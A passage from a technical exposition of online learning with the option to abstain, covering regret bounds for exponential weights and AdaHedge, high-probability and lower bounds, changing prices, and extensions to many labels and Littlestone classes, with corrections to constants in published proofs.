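R_T ≤ log N / (1 − 2c) + (log N)/2 − (1 − 2c)A/4.

Half the discount keeps the learner's regret below a constant, and the other half lowers the bound further with each abstention. With 1,000 experts, the bound is 349 − 0.005A at c = 0.49 and 38 − 0.05A at c = 0.40. The constants 349 and 38 are almost twice those for the highest permitted learning rate, because the learner adjusts its weights about half as fast.

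A learner that abstains often enough must therefore have negative regret, meaning a lower expected loss than the best expert. If the regret is zero or more, A is at most about 69,800 at c = 0.49 and 760 at c = 0.40, no matter how many rounds the game lasts. (Lemma 4 as printed would allow η = 1 − 2c, which gives limits of about 69,000 and 691.)

For example, when the experts take turns dissenting, the learner abstains in 20 percent of rounds, or 200,000 times in a million. At c = 0.49, the upper bound on its regret is −651, and its actual regret is about −2,000.

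A limit on A that holds whatever the sign of the regret comes from the same inequality. At the imaginary price c′, expected mistakes plus c′A can be no more than L* + log N / η, where L* is the number of mistakes the best expert makes. Expected mistakes cannot be negative, and c′ equals (1 + 2c)/4, so

A ≤ 4(L* + log N / (1 − 2c) + (log N)/2) / (1 + 2c).

For 1,000 experts, the limits are as follows.

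| Mistakes by the best expert (L*) | Most abstentions at c = 0.40 | Most abstentions at c = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 705 |
| 1,000 | 2,307 | 2,725 |
| 10,000 | 22,307 | 20,907 |

If one expert is never wrong, the number of abstentions has a fixed limit, however long the game runs. Otherwise the learner may abstain roughly twice for each mistake the best expert makes, which can be a large share of all rounds on hard data. If the best expert errs 300,000 times in a million rounds, the limit at c = 0.49 is about 607,000 abstentions, which would matter a great deal if each one sent a case to a person. If the learner did abstain that often, its regret would be −2,685 or lower, so it would still do better than the best expert when each abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake.

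These limits apply to the expected number of abstentions, A. For a fixed sequence of labels, the actual number has a standard deviation of at most √A, so if A is 69,800, a typical run is within a few hundred of it.

A learner can also restart without raising its regret bound once its regret is certain to be negative. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi prove this for curved losses in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, and they add that their applications carry over to abstention. An abstaining learner would keep a running sum of its abstention probabilities. When the sum passes 69,800 at c = 0.49, or 760 at c = 0.40, the bound guarantees that the learner's expected loss so far is no higher than any expert's. It can then reset all the weights to 1 and compete with whichever expert is best from then on. Only the rounds after the last restart can add to its regret, so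 the overall bound stays at 349 for c = 0.49 and 38 for c = 0.40, against a benchmark that may change experts at every restart.

### When a single run is unlucky

Regret in a single run can exceed a bound on expected regret. With the rotating dissenters, the learner abstains with probability 0.2 in every round. Its loss is 0.49 if it abstains; otherwise it is 0 when the majority is right and 1 when the majority is wrong. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.2 in each round and 0.2√T over T rounds, or 197 for a million rounds and 1,970 for 100 million. In games this long, the guarantee of 176 on average is a poor guide to the regret in one run, because the random draws alone can shift the total by that much.

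The usual way to extend a bound on expected loss to single runs would lose the fast rate. It relies on a standard inequality that uses only the fact that each round's loss lies between 0 and 1. At 99 percent confidence, the inequality allows the actual total loss over T rounds to exceed the expected total by √(T log 100 / 2), or 1,517 when T is a million. This excess grows like √T, which is the slow rate.

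But the draws matter only in rounds where the learner might either answer or abstain. When the experts are unanimous, the learner always answers, so its loss isn't random. The learner gets a discount in every round with randomness, because each has some chance of abstention. In the example with the dissenters, the standard deviation of the learner's loss and its expected lead over the best expert are both about 20 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the standard deviation is 197 and the expected lead is 2,000, so the learner would end up behind only if its loss were about ten standard deviations above its expected value.

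### A bound for nearly every run

*A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* turns this observation into a general proof, using AdaHedge with abstention. The first step is Lemma 22, which is van der Hoeven's earlier argument with the number a left open:

total expected loss ≤ L* + log N / a + (4/3) log N + 2 − (1 − 2c − a)A/2.

The earlier proof set a to 1 − 2c, which uses the whole discount to offset the variance of the experts' losses. The new proof sets a to half that, which doubles the term log N / a and leaves −(1 − 2c)A/4 at the end, as in the derivation above.

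Lemma 22 holds in every run because AdaHedge's weights depend on the experts' predictions and the labels, not on the learner's own draws. The left-hand side is the sum of each round's expected loss given everything that has happened so far, and A is now the sum of the abstention probabilities along the run. We still have to account for the difference between the learner's actual losses and these expected losses.

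For this, the proof uses Freedman's inequality, which limits a sum of random deviations in terms of their variances. For any λ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviations add up to at most

log(1/δ)/λ + 0.72λ × (the sum of their variances).

In Theorem 23, the three researchers bound the variance in each round by 7/4 of the abstention probability and round 0.72 up to 3/4. The second term is then at most (21/16)λA. The reserve of (1 − 2c)A/4 cancels it if λ is no more than (4/21)(1 − 2c). With λ at that value, the result is

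actual regret ≤ 2 log N / (1 − 2c) + 21 log(1/δ) / (4(1 − 2c)) + (4/3) log N + 2,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend on T, and it is of order (log N + log(1/δ))/(1 − 2c).

The printed theorem differs from this in two ways. First, it leaves out L*, so, read literally, it would limit the learner's total loss to a constant even if every expert were wrong half the time. The corresponding formula in the main text correctly subtracts the best expert's loss. Second, the theorem's constant in front of log(1/δ) is 21/8, half of what the argument supports, because the printed proof uses λ = (8/21)(1 − 2c), twice the value that the reserve can cover. That λ also leaves a positive term that grows with A.

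Neither slip changes the order of the bound, but the constants are large. With 1,000 experts, c = 0.49 and 99 percent confidence, the corrected bound is about 1,911. For a learner that must answer, the corresponding bound over a million rounds is 1,858 + 1,517 = 3,375, so abstention helps at that length. Over 100,000 rounds, however, that learner's bound is only 1,067, which is lower than 1,911.

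Much of the 1,911 comes from the loose estimate of the variance. In any round, the learner's random draw selects one of two losses, which differ by c if the majority label is right and by 1 − c if it is wrong. The variance is therefore at most (1 − c)² times the abstention probability. At c = 0.49, that factor is 0.26 instead of 1.75, so the reserve can cover a larger λ and the bound drops to 874. This calculation also shows that the printed constant of 21/8 is valid after all for any c above 0.05.

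The argument requires only that part of the discount is unused, so it applies equally to exponential weights with the halfway learning rate. The table shows the bounds for 1,000 experts. The last two rows use the sharper variance estimate.

| Learner and type of guarantee | Regret bound at c = 0.40 | Regret bound at c = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, highest learning rate, on average | 21 | 176 |
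| AdaHedge with abstention, on average | 46 | 357 |
| Exponential weights, halfway learning rate, in 99 percent of runs | 62 | 521 |
| AdaHedge with abstention, in 99 percent of runs | 104 | 874 |

Requiring more confidence increases these figures only a little, because they depend on δ only through its logarithm. Reducing the failure probability δ from 1 percent to one in a million triples log(1/δ), which raises the bound for AdaHedge at c = 0.49 from 874 to about 1,218.

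In some models of abstention, the bound on mistakes holds in every run. One is the model of inserted inputs that Blanchard and colleagues study, where a learner that knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs makes at most d log(1 + T) / log(4/3) mistakes in T rounds. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the available predictors can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most two. The proof tracks a measure of the uncertainty remaining among the predictors that fit all the labels so far, and each mistake reduces this measure by at least a quarter.

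This works because the labels are realizable, meaning that some predictor in the class is never wrong, so the learner can discard a predictor for good after one mistake. In the game with experts, even the best expert may be wrong thousands of times, and no constant bound on regret can hold for every outcome of the learner's random draws. If one did, the learner could fix the draws in advance and become a deterministic learner with the same guarantee, which Cover's two-expert example rules out.

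## What happens as the price approaches one half

The constant bounds on regret all contain the factor 1/(1 − 2c), which grows without limit as the price c approaches one half. With 1,000 experts, exponential weights with abstention guarantees a regret of at most 176 at c = 0.49, 1,730 at c = 0.499 and 17,273 at c = 0.4999. A learner that must always answer can guarantee a regret of at most 1,858 over a million rounds, so at c = 0.4999 the option to abstain does not improve the guarantee over that many rounds. Neu and Zhivotovskiy proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth as c approaches one half.

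### A lower bound for every learner

Their Theorem 9 covers prices between 1/4 and 1/2, any number of experts N from two upward, and games of at least 4 log N rounds. For each such case there is a set of N experts with which every learner, however it uses its random numbers, has a regret on some sequence of at least a fixed fraction of

the smaller of log N / (1 − 2c) and √(T log N).

The upper bound has the same two terms, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant factors.

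The proof turns the price into the shape of a loss function. Write the two labels as −1/2 and +1/2 instead of 0 and 1, and treat an abstention as the prediction 0, halfway between them. Then let the loss be

|label − prediction|^q

for some power q. A right answer is at distance 0 from the label and has no loss. A wrong answer is at distance 1, and 1 to any power is 1. An abstention is at distance 1/2 from either label, so its loss is (1/2)^q, which equals c when q = log₂(1/c).

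A price of 1/4 therefore corresponds to the power q = 2, which gives the squared loss. The power falls to 1.32 at a price of 0.40 and to 1.03 at 0.49. At c = 1/2 it reaches 1, which gives the absolute loss, a loss with no curvature. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy had used the same coding a year earlier to prove their upper bound for fixed samples.

*Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (Audibert, 2009) had already given a lower bound for these power losses. It studied a learner that receives n independent labeled cases and aims to produce one prediction rule whose expected loss on new cases is close to that of the best of N given rules. For q between 1 and 2, the smallest excess loss that a learner can guarantee is of order log N / ((q − 1)n), provided q − 1 is more than about √(log₂ N / (4n)). For q closer to 1 than that, it is of order √(log N / n). For c between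 1/4 and 1/2, q − 1 is between 1.44 and 2 times 1 − 2c, so the two are equivalent up to a constant factor.

### From rounds to a fixed sample

Neu and Zhivotovskiy use a standard technique, online-to-batch conversion, to apply a result about fixed samples to a game with rounds. They run the online learner through T independent random cases in order. Before each round, they save the rule that the learner's current weights define for handling any case. At the end, they pick one of the T saved rules at random and use it on all new cases.

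The rule saved before round 7 depends only on the first six cases, so its expected loss on case 7 equals its expected loss on any future case. The same holds for every round, so the average expected loss of the T rules on a new case equals the learner's expected total loss divided by T.

An online learner with low regret would therefore yield a fixed-sample rule with low excess loss, so if no fixed-sample rule can guarantee an excess below some number b, no online learner can guarantee a regret below bT. This holds even though regret is measured against the best expert in hindsight, because that expert makes on average no more mistakes than the expert with the lowest error rate. Here b is of order log N / ((q − 1)T), so bT is of order log N / (q − 1), which is of order log N / (1 − 2c).

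Prices very close to one half violate Audibert's condition on q. The proof covers them by using the fact that a higher price never helps the learner, so the lower bound at the highest price that meets the condition also applies to them. That bound is of order √(T log N).

One step in the printed proof doesn't work as described. Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume that in Audibert's hard examples each case fully determines its label. With such labels, a learner can abstain the first time it sees a case and answer correctly from then on, so the bound is only of order c log N, without the factor 1/(1 − 2c). That factor requires noisy labels, for which the best predictions under the power loss lie strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, but the experts in the game can predict only the endpoints.

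### Coin flips give the same bound directly

The theorem is true all the same, and fair coin flips prove it without any conversion. No learner can do better on them than to abstain every time, so with experts that guess independently, every learner's regret is at least about

√(T log N / 2) − (1/2 − c)T.

As before, the regret peaks at log N / (4(1 − 2c)) and then falls. The environment can prevent the fall by no longer flipping coins after the peak and making all the experts right in every later round. The experts then lose nothing more, so the learner can't reduce its regret. If the game ends before the peak, the regret is at least half of √(T log N / 2).

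For the lead of the luckiest of 1,000 experts, the table uses the more exact figure of 1.62√T.

| Price (c) | Lowest worst-case regret coin flips allow any learner | Upper bound for exponential weights with abstention | Rounds after which the upper bound beats the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 | 21 | 124 |
| 0.49 | 66 | 176 | 9,000 |
| 0.499 | 656 | 1,730 | 867,000 |
| 0.4999 | 6,560 | 17,273 | 86 million |

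The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about three. Audibert's constants, even if accepted as stated, give a lower bound of only 1.7 at c = 0.49.

### Prices below one quarter

Theorem 9 leaves out prices under 1/4, where q is above 2 and, as c falls, soon far exceeds any fixed multiple of 1 − 2c. Audibert's bound extends to these powers, with a factor of (1/2)^q, which is c. A simple game shows where this factor comes from. The labels in the first ⌊log₂ N⌋ rounds are fair coin flips, and the experts cover every possible sequence of answers. One expert is right in every round, while the learner's expected loss is at least c per round. So the expected regret is at least c⌊log₂ N⌋.

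As c goes to zero, this lower bound vanishes, but the upper bound for exponential weights with abstention falls only to log N. The upper bound can't be tight at c = 0, because a learner could then abstain every time and never have positive regret.

A different abstention rule narrows the gap. Neu and Zhivotovskiy do not consider it, but it follows from the same comparison of expected loss with mix loss. Let s be the share of the weight on the minority label, and let the learner abstain with probability

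log(1 + s(e^η − 1)) / (η(1 − c)).

This makes its expected loss equal to the mix loss when the majority is wrong. When the majority is right, the expected loss is at most the mix loss as long as η is at most log((1 − c)/c). The regret is then at most log N / log((1 − c)/c). With 1,000 experts and c = 0.01, this bound is 1.5, compared with 7.0 for the original rule and a lower bound of 0.09. The new rule also justifies the constant that Neu and Zhivotovskiy printed, log N / (2(1 − 2c)), because log((1 − c)/c) is never less than 2(1 − 2c).

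For fixed samples, the effect of a low price depends on what the learner is trying to learn. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, notes that earlier work, including Neu and Zhivotovskiy's, did not settle this dependence, and works it out for problems in which some predictor is never wrong. Abstention gives no gain when the price c is one half or more. As c falls toward zero, abstention reduces the best achievable loss by a factor of order 1/c if the predictors are thresholds on a line. If they are intervals and the sample is large, the reduction is only a constant factor, however low c is. For monotone conjunctions, which predict 1 only if certain features are all present, the factor is of order log(1/c) when there are many features and the sample is large.

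### How close is too close

The fast and slow guarantees are equal when

1 − 2c ≈ √(log N / (2T)).

For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, this happens at a price of about 0.4991. At that price, a learner that abstained in every round would save a total of about 930 compared with one that tossed a coin each time. This discount would offset only half the lead of the luckiest expert, who could be about 1,860 ahead of the coin-tosser according to the formula for coin flips. The discount can exceed the lead before the game ends only at lower prices.

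Abstaining at any fixed price below one half improves the guarantee if the game lasts long enough. If the gap between the price and one half becomes ten times smaller, the game must last a hundred times longer before the guarantee improves.

If the price depends on the length of the game, the best possible regret can grow at rates between fast and slow. Audibert traces the same transition for power losses as q approaches 1. In terms of prices, if 1 − 2c equals (log N / T)^u for some u between 0 and 1/2, the best possible regret is of order (log N)^(1−u) · T^u. For u = 1/4 and 1,000 experts, the price is 0.474 for a million rounds and 0.492 for 100 million. The upper bound rises from 71 to 217, roughly tripling, because the regret grows like the fourth root of T.

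### Prices that change from round to round

In many settings the price won't stay fixed. If abstaining means asking a specialist, the specialist's time may be worth more on some days than others. Van der Hoeven's bound for changing prices uses the highest price in the game, so a single round priced at 0.4999 makes its constant term very large.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy avoid this by counting the expensive rounds. Let c_t be the price in round t, never above one half. Their Proposition 5 states that, for any learning rate η,

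R_T ≤ log N / η + (η/8) × (number of rounds with 2(1 − 2c_t) < η).

In a round that meets the condition in brackets, the price is too close to one half for the learning rate, and the expected loss may exceed the mix loss. The excess is at most η/8, as it is for a learner that must answer. In all other rounds the expected loss is at most the mix loss, so those rounds add nothing. (With the correction to Lemma 4, the condition becomes (1 − 2c_t)/(1 − c_t) < η.)

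Suppose the price is 0.40 in 990,000 of a million rounds and one half in the other 10,000. With 1,000 experts and η = 0.074, the bound is 186, which equals the slow-rate guarantee for a game of 10,000 rounds. The bound is the same regardless of when those 10,000 rounds occur.

A more gradual spread of prices gives intermediate rates. Neu and Zhivotovskiy borrow the form of Tsybakov's condition, which limits how many cases have label probabilities near one half, and apply it to prices. For some constants β > 0 and α between 0 and 1, and for every x > 0, the share of rounds priced within x of one half must be at most

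β · x^(α/(1−α)).

Corollary 7 then gives a regret of order (log N)^(1/(2−α)) · T^((1−α)/(2−α)). At α = 0 this is the slow rate, √(T log N), and as α approaches 1 the exponent of T goes to zero.

Suppose the prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. The share of rounds within x of one half is 2x, so α = 1/2 and β = 2, and the regret is of order (log N)^(2/3) · T^(1/3). The number of rounds priced too high for a learning rate η is proportional to ηT. Each adds at most η/8 to the regret, so their total is at most proportional to η²T. Lowering η shrinks this total but raises the log N / η term, and the two balance when η is proportional to (log N / T)^(1/3), which gives the cube root of T in the regret.

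With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, a good choice is η = 0.038. The price of abstaining is then too high in about 19,400 rounds, all with prices above 0.490, and these rounds add at most 92 to the regret. The term log N / η adds 182, for a total of at most 274, compared with 1,858 for a learner that cannot abstain.

Whoever runs the system may be able to check this condition, which concerns only the prices, or even arrange for it to hold.

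The same reasoning applies to curved losses without abstention. If the loss is |label − prediction|^q and q changes from round to round, a similar limit on how often q is close to 1 gives the same intermediate rates. Neu and Zhivotovskiy present this as a response to an open question that Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth raised in 1998.

### Learning without knowing the prices in advance

The learner in Proposition 5 would have to know all the prices beforehand to choose η well. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's Algorithm 2 removes this requirement. It starts with η = 1 and a counter d = 1. Each round runs as follows.

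1. The learner computes the weighted vote and abstains or answers as before.
2. It sees the label and the price c_t.
3. If η ≥ 1 − 2c_t, it adds 1 to d.
4. It sets η to √(log N / d), or to 1 if that is smaller, and recomputes every expert's weight from its total number of mistakes.

The learning rate falls only after rounds whose price was too high for it. Rounds with lower prices do not change it, however many there are. The learner sees each price only after it has decided whether to abstain.

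The stated bound on the regret of Algorithm 2 in Theorem 8 is (15/8)R* + (5/4)√log N, where R* is the best bound that Proposition 5 could give a learner that knew every price in advance. The proof supports only a factor of 15/4 in place of 15/8, because it uses R* ≥ 2 log N / η for the best η but shows only that R* ≥ log N / η. The larger factor doesn't change the order of the bound.

In the game where the price is one half for 10,000 rounds and 0.40 for the rest, the count d ends at no more than about 10,170. The final learning rate is 0.026, and adding up the terms in the proof gives a bound of 331. If the schedule were known, the bound would be 186.

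Van der Hoeven's learner, AdaHedge with abstention, does slightly better here and never uses the prices at all. Van der Hoeven remarks that a small change to the proof gives a result like Theorem 8 and leaves it as an exercise. The number a in that proof can take any positive value. In rounds where 1 − 2c_t is at least a, the discount on abstentions covers the variance term, and each of the other rounds adds at most a/4. Hence, for every a,

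R_T ≤ log N / a + (a/4) × (number of rounds with 1 − 2c_t < a) + (4/3) log N + 2.

With a = 0.053, the bound in the same game is 274.

### An action the experts lack

Neu and Zhivotovskiy accept that a key reason for the fast rate is that the learner can abstain and the experts cannot. They argue that this advantage does not fully explain the rate, because abstaining at a price just below one half is barely better than tossing a coin and cannot by itself beat a good expert.

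Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy similarly note that, on a fixed sample, a rule with a low total loss can't abstain often. At c = 0.49, for instance, a learner with an average loss of 0.05 per round can abstain in at most about 10 percent of rounds. The lower bound also supports the reply. If the option to abstain were enough to beat the best expert, the learner could keep its regret at or below zero. But with 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, any learner can end up with a regret of about 66.

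The reply applies to good experts, but the slow rate comes from sequences on which no expert is much better than chance. On those sequences, most of the improvement in regret comes from the discount. If the learner tosses a coin whenever it would have abstained, it uses only the experts' two actions, and the regret bound for AdaHedge with 1,000 experts and 34,500 expected abstentions is about 702. At c = 0.49, abstaining costs 0.01 less than a coin toss, which lowers the bound by 345 to 357.

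So the objection is right about where the improvement comes from and that the choice of benchmark matters. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, show that in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request, the gain from abstention disappears if the benchmark may abstain too. Montasser, working with inserted inputs, also considers a benchmark that counts the best predictor's mistakes only in rounds where the learner answered. The learner then gets no credit for skipping rounds in which that predictor was wrong. Balancing the guarantees for excess mistakes and for abstentions on ordinary inputs makes both grow like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class of predictors.

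But fast rates commonly rely on an action that the benchmark lacks. For the squared loss, Audibert points out that a learner that picks one of the N given rules is in general not optimal. It has to look outside the set, for example by averaging several rules, which may give a prediction that none of them makes. When labels are coded as −1/2 and +1/2, an abstention is a prediction of this kind, because it is the midpoint, 0, and each expert always chooses one of the endpoints.

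Regret can also be negative without abstention. For the squared loss, with labels and predictions between −1 and 1, *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* bounds the regret by 32 log N minus half the sum of the squared differences between the learner's predictions and the best expert's. A learner whose predictions often differ a lot from the best expert's must therefore have a lower total loss than that expert.

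The squared loss fixes the loss at the midpoint at a quarter of the loss from a full mistake, but in the abstention game someone has to choose the loss c for abstaining. If an abstention really does less than half the harm of a mistake, setting c below one half reflects a real reduction in harm, and the learner deserves credit for it. But if the true harm is 0.6 and c is set at 0.49 only to obtain the theorem, the regret bound leaves out 0.11 for every abstention.

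Some later algorithms also limit how much the learner abstains. Zhu and Nowak's classifier abstains only when abstaining is the best choice, and it still needs exponentially fewer labels than ordinary learning from random samples. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (2021) applies abstention to online linear optimization, where the learner picks a point in a ball in each round and its loss is the inner product of that point with a vector it hasn't yet seen. Choosing the center of the ball, which is like tossing a coin instead of following the experts, gives a loss of zero. Abstaining gives a loss slightly below zero, by a fixed multiple of the vector's squared length. The learner is again compared with a strategy that chooses the same point in every round and never abstains. The paper also treats the amount by which abstaining lowers the loss below zero as the price of that abstention,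 and the expected total price is at most 20 times the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If every vector has length 1, this bound is 20√T, so the share of rounds in which the learner abstains goes to zero as the game gets longer.

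## More than two labels and infinitely many predictors

So far, every question has had two possible answers and the learner has had a finite list of N experts. A program that sorts pictures may have thousands of labels, and a rule such as "raise an alarm if the reading is above x" has infinitely many versions, one for each x. Neu and Zhivotovskiy extend their algorithm to both situations. Extra labels leave the regret bound unchanged. Infinite sets of rules add a factor of about log T, and the method works for only some of them.

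### Many labels

Suppose there are K labels. Each expert predicts one of them, and the learner either predicts one or abstains. Abstaining incurs a fixed loss c below 1/2, and predicting any wrong label incurs a loss of 1. The learner updates the weights as before and adds up the weight of the experts predicting each label. The largest share of the total weight on any one label is p*.

- If p* is below 1/2, the learner abstains with certainty.
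- Otherwise it abstains with probability 2(1 − p*) and names the leading label with the remaining probability.

With two labels, one of them always has at least half the weight, so this is the original rule.

Suppose there are three labels, A, B and C, with c = 0.49 and η = 0.04. If their vote shares are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the learner abstains. A has the largest share, but B and C together have more. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the learner abstains with probability 0.6 and answers A with probability 0.4.

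| Vote shares (A, B, C) | True label | Expected loss, copying a random expert | Mix loss | Expected loss with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | A | 0.6 | 0.595 | 0.490 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | B | 0.65 | 0.645 | 0.490 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | C | 0.75 | 0.746 | 0.490 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | A | 0.3 | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | B | 0.8 | 0.797 | 0.694 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | C | 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.694 |

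The learner's expected loss is below the mix loss in every row, and the proof for two labels explains why. If no label has half the weight, at least half the weight is on wrong experts whatever the true label is, so the mix loss is at least as high as for an even split, where it exceeds c. If A has 70 percent of the weight and is wrong, the learner's expected loss is 0.694, as it would be with two labels. But the mix loss is higher than with two labels, because some of the experts who voted against A were wrong too.

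Theorem 12 therefore gives the same regret bound for any number of labels K as for two. The learning rate needs the same small correction. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.49, the corrected bound is 176 whether there are two labels or two million.

Without abstention, the number of labels can affect the regret bound. Gaptron, van der Hoeven's algorithm for learners that must answer, picks one of the K labels at random when none has a probability above one half. That guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The proof compares this error probability with the logistic loss of the algorithm's own probabilities, which is at least 1 in such a round, so the margin between them can be as small as 1/K. Gaptron's learning rate has to shrink with this margin, and its regret bound grows in proportion to K.

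### Why the price must still be below one half

With ten labels, a random guess is wrong 90 percent of the time. Abstaining at a price of 0.8 is better than guessing at random, but that may not be enough for a fast rate.

With ten labels, a loss of 0.8 for abstaining does not guarantee a fast rate, because the environment does not have to use all ten. It can flip a fair coin between two of them, with experts that also guess between those two. A learner that tosses its own coin then has an expected loss of 1/2, so abstaining doesn't help and the slow rate returns. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the luckiest expert again makes about 1,620 fewer mistakes than the learner.

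Abstaining at a price of 0.8 helps on some sequences. If all ten labels are equally likely, each abstention saves 0.1 on average compared with a guess. But a guarantee for every sequence must also hold when only two labels are tied. Embedding a two-label problem in this way also carries over the earlier lower bound, so for c between 1/4 and 1/2 no algorithm can improve on Theorem 12 by more than a constant factor.

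### The Littlestone dimension

If the learner competes with an infinite set of rules, log N is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Yet some infinite sets are easy to learn. Suppose each rule assigns label 1 to exactly one case and 0 to all others. If one of these rules is always right, a learner can answer 0 until it makes a mistake, and that single mistake identifies the rule.

The Littlestone dimension, L, measures this kind of difficulty. It is the largest number of mistakes that an environment can force on every deterministic learner that must answer, while at least one rule in the set fits all the labels. The environment's strategy is a mistake tree. Each node is a case with one branch for each label, and each path from top to bottom must fit some rule. L is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths all have the same length.

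*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses four threshold rules as an example. Cases are numbered with whole numbers, and the rule with cutoff i, for i from 1 to 4, predicts 1 for cases up to i and 0 for higher ones. One mistake tree for these rules starts with case 3.

| Label of case 3 | Next case | Label of that case | Cutoff that fits |
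|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The environment first shows case 3 and labels it so that the learner's answer is wrong. Depending on that label, it then shows case 2 or case 4 and does the same. The learner has made two mistakes, and one rule still fits. A tree with three levels would need eight different rules, so the Littlestone dimension is 2. The same counting shows that L is at most log₂ N for a set of N rules.

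Littlestone also found the Standard Optimal Algorithm, a learner that makes at most L mistakes when some rule is perfect. For each label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would still fit if that label were correct. It predicts the label with the higher dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

### Turning rules into experts

When no rule is perfect, the learner cannot discard a rule after one mistake. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) solved this problem by building a finite list of experts that can imitate every rule in the set.

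There is one expert for each possible set of at most L rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses the algorithm's answer in the rounds in its set. It updates the algorithm as if the expert's own answers were the true labels.

This list is large enough because, for every rule, it contains an expert that agrees with that rule in every round. If the rule had generated the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would have made at most L mistakes on them, and the matching expert is the one that reverses the algorithm's answer in exactly those rounds. The best expert is therefore at least as good as the best rule.

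When each rule assigns label 1 to a single case, a game of three rounds needs four experts. One always answers 0. Each of the other three first answers 1 in a different round, and then answers 1 again whenever the case from that round returns.

The list has at most (eT/L)^L experts if T is at least L, and the logarithm of that number is L log(eT/L). Putting this in place of log N gives Neu and Zhivotovskiy's Corollary 13, for two labels:

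R_T ≤ the smaller of L log(eT/L) / (2(1 − 2c)) and √(LT log(eT/L) / 2).

The logarithm of T appears because a longer game has more possible sets of rounds, and so needs more experts. With the corrected learning rate, the first term becomes (1 − c)·L log(eT/L) / (1 − 2c). The table uses this version for L = 3. It also includes √(LT/8), a lower bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for learners that cannot abstain.

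| Rounds (T) | Must answer, lower bound for any learner | Must answer, upper bound with these experts | May abstain at c = 0.49, upper bound | May abstain at c = 0.40, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61 | 370 | 370 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 612 | 4,536 | 1,049 | 123 |
| 100,000,000 | 6,124 | 52,424 | 1,402 | 165 |

At c = 0.49, multiplying the number of rounds by 100 adds about 350 to the first term of the bound. In the row for a million rounds, 1,049 is well below 4,536 but above 612. Those figures alone therefore do not prove that a learner that can abstain at c = 0.49 beats every learner that must answer, but the figures for 100 million rounds do.

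The algorithm is impractical in this form. For L = 3 and a million rounds, the list has about 170 quadrillion experts. Each expert must also repeatedly compute Littlestone dimensions, which is hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the logarithm is necessary

For some sets of rules, no algorithm can remove the log T. One example is the set of rules that assign label 1 to exactly k of infinitely many cases, for which L = k. Suppose one of these rules generates the labels, but noise flips each label with a fixed probability γ below one half. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for some choice of rule and cases, a learner that must answer will contradict the true rule at least on the order of k log T times. When there are many cases, some whose true label isn't 1 will get that label several times in a row by chance, so the learner needs repeated evidence before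 it can trust a 1.

Their theorem does not cover abstention but extends to it easily. With γ chosen below c, each abstention has an expected loss c − γ higher than the true rule's, and each answer that contradicts the rule has an expected loss 1 − 2γ higher. If the learner's regret grew more slowly than k log T, replacing its abstentions with arbitrary answers would give a learner that never abstains and contradicts the rule less often than the theorem allows. So for any fixed price between 0 and 1/2, regret on these sets of rules must be at least of order log T.

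For every set of rules, regret must also grow with L and with 1/(1 − 2c). This follows from how Ben-David and colleagues prove their lower bound of √(LT/8). The environment follows a path down the mistake tree, repeating the case at each node T/L times with coin-flip labels and then taking the branch for the more frequent label. Some rule agrees with the more frequent label at every node, so at each node it makes at least √(T/(8L)) fewer mistakes on average than a learner that must answer.

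If the learner may abstain, the environment can shorten each block to about 1/(8(1 − 2c)²) rounds, or roughly 312 at c = 0.49. After the last block, it chooses every label to fit the rule. The same calculation then shows that any learner has regret of at least about L/(16(1 − 2c)) in a long enough game.

### The best rates without abstention

For two labels, the best possible regret without abstention is of order √(LT), as *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) restates. Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound with an extra factor of √(log T), which Alon and colleagues removed in 2021.

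*Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) proves that the optimal regret is still of order √(LT) for any number of labels, even infinitely many. Each node of the mistake tree still has two branches, but they may carry any two different labels. An earlier bound by Daniely and colleagues grew with the number of labels. Hanneke and colleagues removed that dependence in 2023 but left an extra factor of √(log(eT/L)), which the new proof removes.

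The experts that Hanneke and colleagues introduced also work with abstention. With many labels, reversing an answer is no longer possible, because knowing that one label is wrong does not identify the right one. Each of these experts instead updates only on the true labels from its own set of at most L rounds. For every rule and every sequence, some expert on the list makes at most L more mistakes than the rule, and the list is no longer than before. Applying Theorem 12 to it gives a regret of at most

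L + (1 − c)·L log(eT/L) / (1 − 2c)

for any number of labels. For L = 3, c = 0.49 and a million rounds, this is 1,052. Neither paper states this bound, but it follows from combining the two results.

### Threshold rules on a line

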